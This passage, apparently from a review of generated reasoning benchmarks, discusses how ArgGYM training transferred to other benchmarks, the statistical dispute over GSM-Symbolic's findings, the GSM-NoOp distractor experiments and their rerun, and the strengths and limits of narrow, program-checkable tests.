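The model improved by 29.6 points on combinations of task and level that it had not practiced, and from 6.2% to 38.4% on levels 13 to 15. Memorized answers can't explain these gains, so the model had learned methods that work across much of the generator. But its success rate rose far more on the six tasks that involve adding statements to bring about a result (from 24.4% to 80.0%) than on the six that involve analysis or translation into formal rules (from 16.4% to 26.6%).

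The team also tested the model on 13 outside benchmarks before and after training. The table gives seven of them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| δ-NLI | Whether new evidence strengthens a conclusion | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| DEFREASING | General rules with exceptions | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Belief-R | Revising a conclusion after new evidence | 49.9 | 49.6 |
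| GSM8K | School mathematics | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 73.2 | 78.5 |

The largest gains were in science and programming, which have little to do with ArgGYM. Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more answers within the length limit. Training reduced the share of cut-off answers from 6.6% to 1.5% on GPQA Diamond and from 13.5% to 6.6% on LiveCodeBench. On questions that the model finished both before and after training, the gains were about 2 points, and the GPQA Diamond gain could be due to chance.

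The Belief-R result is harder to reconcile with a general improvement. Much of ArgGYM is about conclusions that new information overturns, yet on Belief-R the model almost never revised a conclusion when it should have, before or after training. BoardgameQA left little room for improvement. The experiment also covers only one training run of one model, so a different model might transfer more.

Training on Reasoning Gym also had mixed effects on other benchmarks. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks. Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than the standard error of about 1.2. On MATH, Llama 3.2 rose from 45.1% to 46.2% and Qwen2.5 from 48.5% to 58.2%. Qwen2.5's gain on MATH is far too large to be due to chance, but some of it may reflect better formatting, which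 the training also rewarded.

Sileo and colleagues distinguish whether a label is correct from whether it helps training. In their comparison of libraries, adding Reasoning Gym items to a model's ordinary training data raised its score on the reading benchmark DROP from 33.1 to 39.2. It also lowered the score on a set of algorithmic problems from 43.6 to 40.7, even though those problems look more like Reasoning Gym's tasks than DROP does.

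A score on a public generator is hard to interpret without knowing what the model trained on. A model that scores 53% on ArgGYM without having trained on its items probably has broader abilities than a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 53% by training on them. Keeping the random seeds secret doesn't solve this, because a model can train on other items from the same templates. A developer would have to keep whole templates private, and ideally whole types of task.

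### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, used generated items to argue that language models don't genuinely reason. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They arranged the 5,000 items into 50 sets, each with one version of every problem, and tested 25 models.

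Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original 100 problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, averaged 41.4%, down from 53%, and Google's Gemma 2 27B averaged 88.3%, down from 92%. GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the originals had leaked into training data. They also hypothesized that models imitate reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically.

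Their significance test treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores. But the original score comes from only 100 problems, so its standard error is about 3.4 points for a model that gets 87% right. When Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) accounted for this uncertainty in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, they found that three models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference.

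Two of the four significant results are doubtful for another reason. The published table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B the same score on the new items, 25.6%, although their scores on the original problems differ by 17 points. It also gives both versions of Llama 3 8B the same score, 74.6%. Someone may have copied a row by mistake.

A model's score may have changed even when a test finds no significant difference. Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so their test treated the original and new problems as unrelated, which makes real drops harder to detect. When they compared scores across seven models from different families, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

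In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests at the 5% level. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

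Larger numbers explain part of the decline. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template made from it draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, for this template, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of flawless arithmetic from 86.6% to 82.1%. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new versions tend to have larger numbers overall. Accounting for this made the change non-significant for four of the eight models.

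Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that models handle numbers of this size well. In a check of one Gemma model's written calculations, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, this small gap lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. That 2.3-point difference is a noticeable part of the model's 7.9-point drop, but not most of it.

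In response to the original paper, the critics argued that some variation between versions of a problem is normal, since even people with a sound method make slips. In a later version of the paper, the Apple team accepted that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so any variation between its versions is a sign of weak reasoning.

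The published spread gives some support to both sides, since the models tended to pass or fail whole templates but the particular names and numbers also mattered. If each set of 100 questions were a fresh, independent sample, GPT-4o's score would vary with a standard deviation of 2.20 points. The actual figure was lower, at 1.87, because all 50 sets share the same templates. It would have been zero if GPT-4o had always passed or always failed each template. The ratio implies a within-template correlation of roughly 1 − (1.87/2.20)², or 0.28, and the same calculation gives 0.48 for Phi-2.

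### Distracting details

The largest drops came from a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's average fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the average for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop from the original problems was significant for every model.

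*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun on three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details, 945 of them usable. Scores dropped by close to the original amount. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the details and kept only the 117 it classified as irrelevant. One rejected detail gave last month's sale price for an item, which a reader might reasonably use. On the 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

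GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because the test used its 2024 version. Its drop also disappeared, so better models can't be the whole explanation, and ambiguous details probably caused much of the original effect. But the filter may also have removed irrelevant details that the reviewing model labeled ambiguous because they misled it as well as the tested models. A second reviewer, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the details instead of 12%, and the two reviewers often disagreed. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, but with only 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of a few points.

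Some of the original failures were plain mistakes. One problem gives today's prices for school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much to pay now. The o1-preview model took 10% off today's prices.

The dispute is partly about whether the labels are correct. A GSM-NoOp label is correct only if the added detail doesn't change the answer, and that is a judgment about how people read the question.

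School problems of this kind are now too easy to separate strong models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 95.7% on GSM8K before its ArgGYM training, slightly above the 95.2% that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for GPT-4o in 2024. Leading models also missed very few of the new GSM8K items in *VeRA*. The 2024 results are evidence about the models of that time, most of them small. Długosz and colleagues also tested no model above 27 billion parameters.

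### The case for narrow, exact tests

A generated test can show precisely where a model is weak. On ArgGYM, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 82.4% of items overall but only 57.5% of those about why an argument fails. Every task uses the same formal rules, so researchers can compare these scores without worrying that some graders were stricter. A generator also lets researchers change one thing at a time. Critics of GSM-Symbolic could identify the effect of larger numbers because the templates define exactly what varies.

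Exact tests can also separate models that score similarly on other benchmarks. Across 12 model configurations, scores on LogicBench, a fixed set of logic questions, ranged only from 81.7% to 85.5%. The same configurations scored between 1.3% and 39.3% on ArgGYM.

The main objection is that authors choose tasks partly because a program can check them. Such tasks usually state every relevant fact and rule, whereas a doctor or lawyer often has to work out which facts matter. GSM-NoOp was meant to test a small part of that skill, but even the two models that reviewed its successor often disagreed about which details were irrelevant. Reinforcement learning may make scores on checkable tasks rise much faster than performance on other work, because developers can train directly on whatever a program can grade. This happened when Qwen3.5-4B was trained on ArgGYM.

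This objection is strongest against broad claims. A model that repeatedly breaks the stated rules of a sound puzzle is weak at following those rules, even if the puzzle resembles nothing in ordinary work. A high score is much weaker evidence of skill, since practice on the generator or clues from the sampler could also produce it. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of general reasoning needs evidence from tasks outside the generator.

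Deveci and colleagues provide a little of that evidence. The 12 configurations ranked similarly on ArgGYM, δ-NLI and LogicNMR, another benchmark about revisable conclusions. ArgGYM's rank correlations with the other two were 0.82 and 0.70. Its correlation with DEFREASING, which also concerns rules with exceptions, was −0.38. With only 12 configurations, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, but it gives no reason to expect that a model's rank on ArgGYM will predict its rank on DEFREASING.
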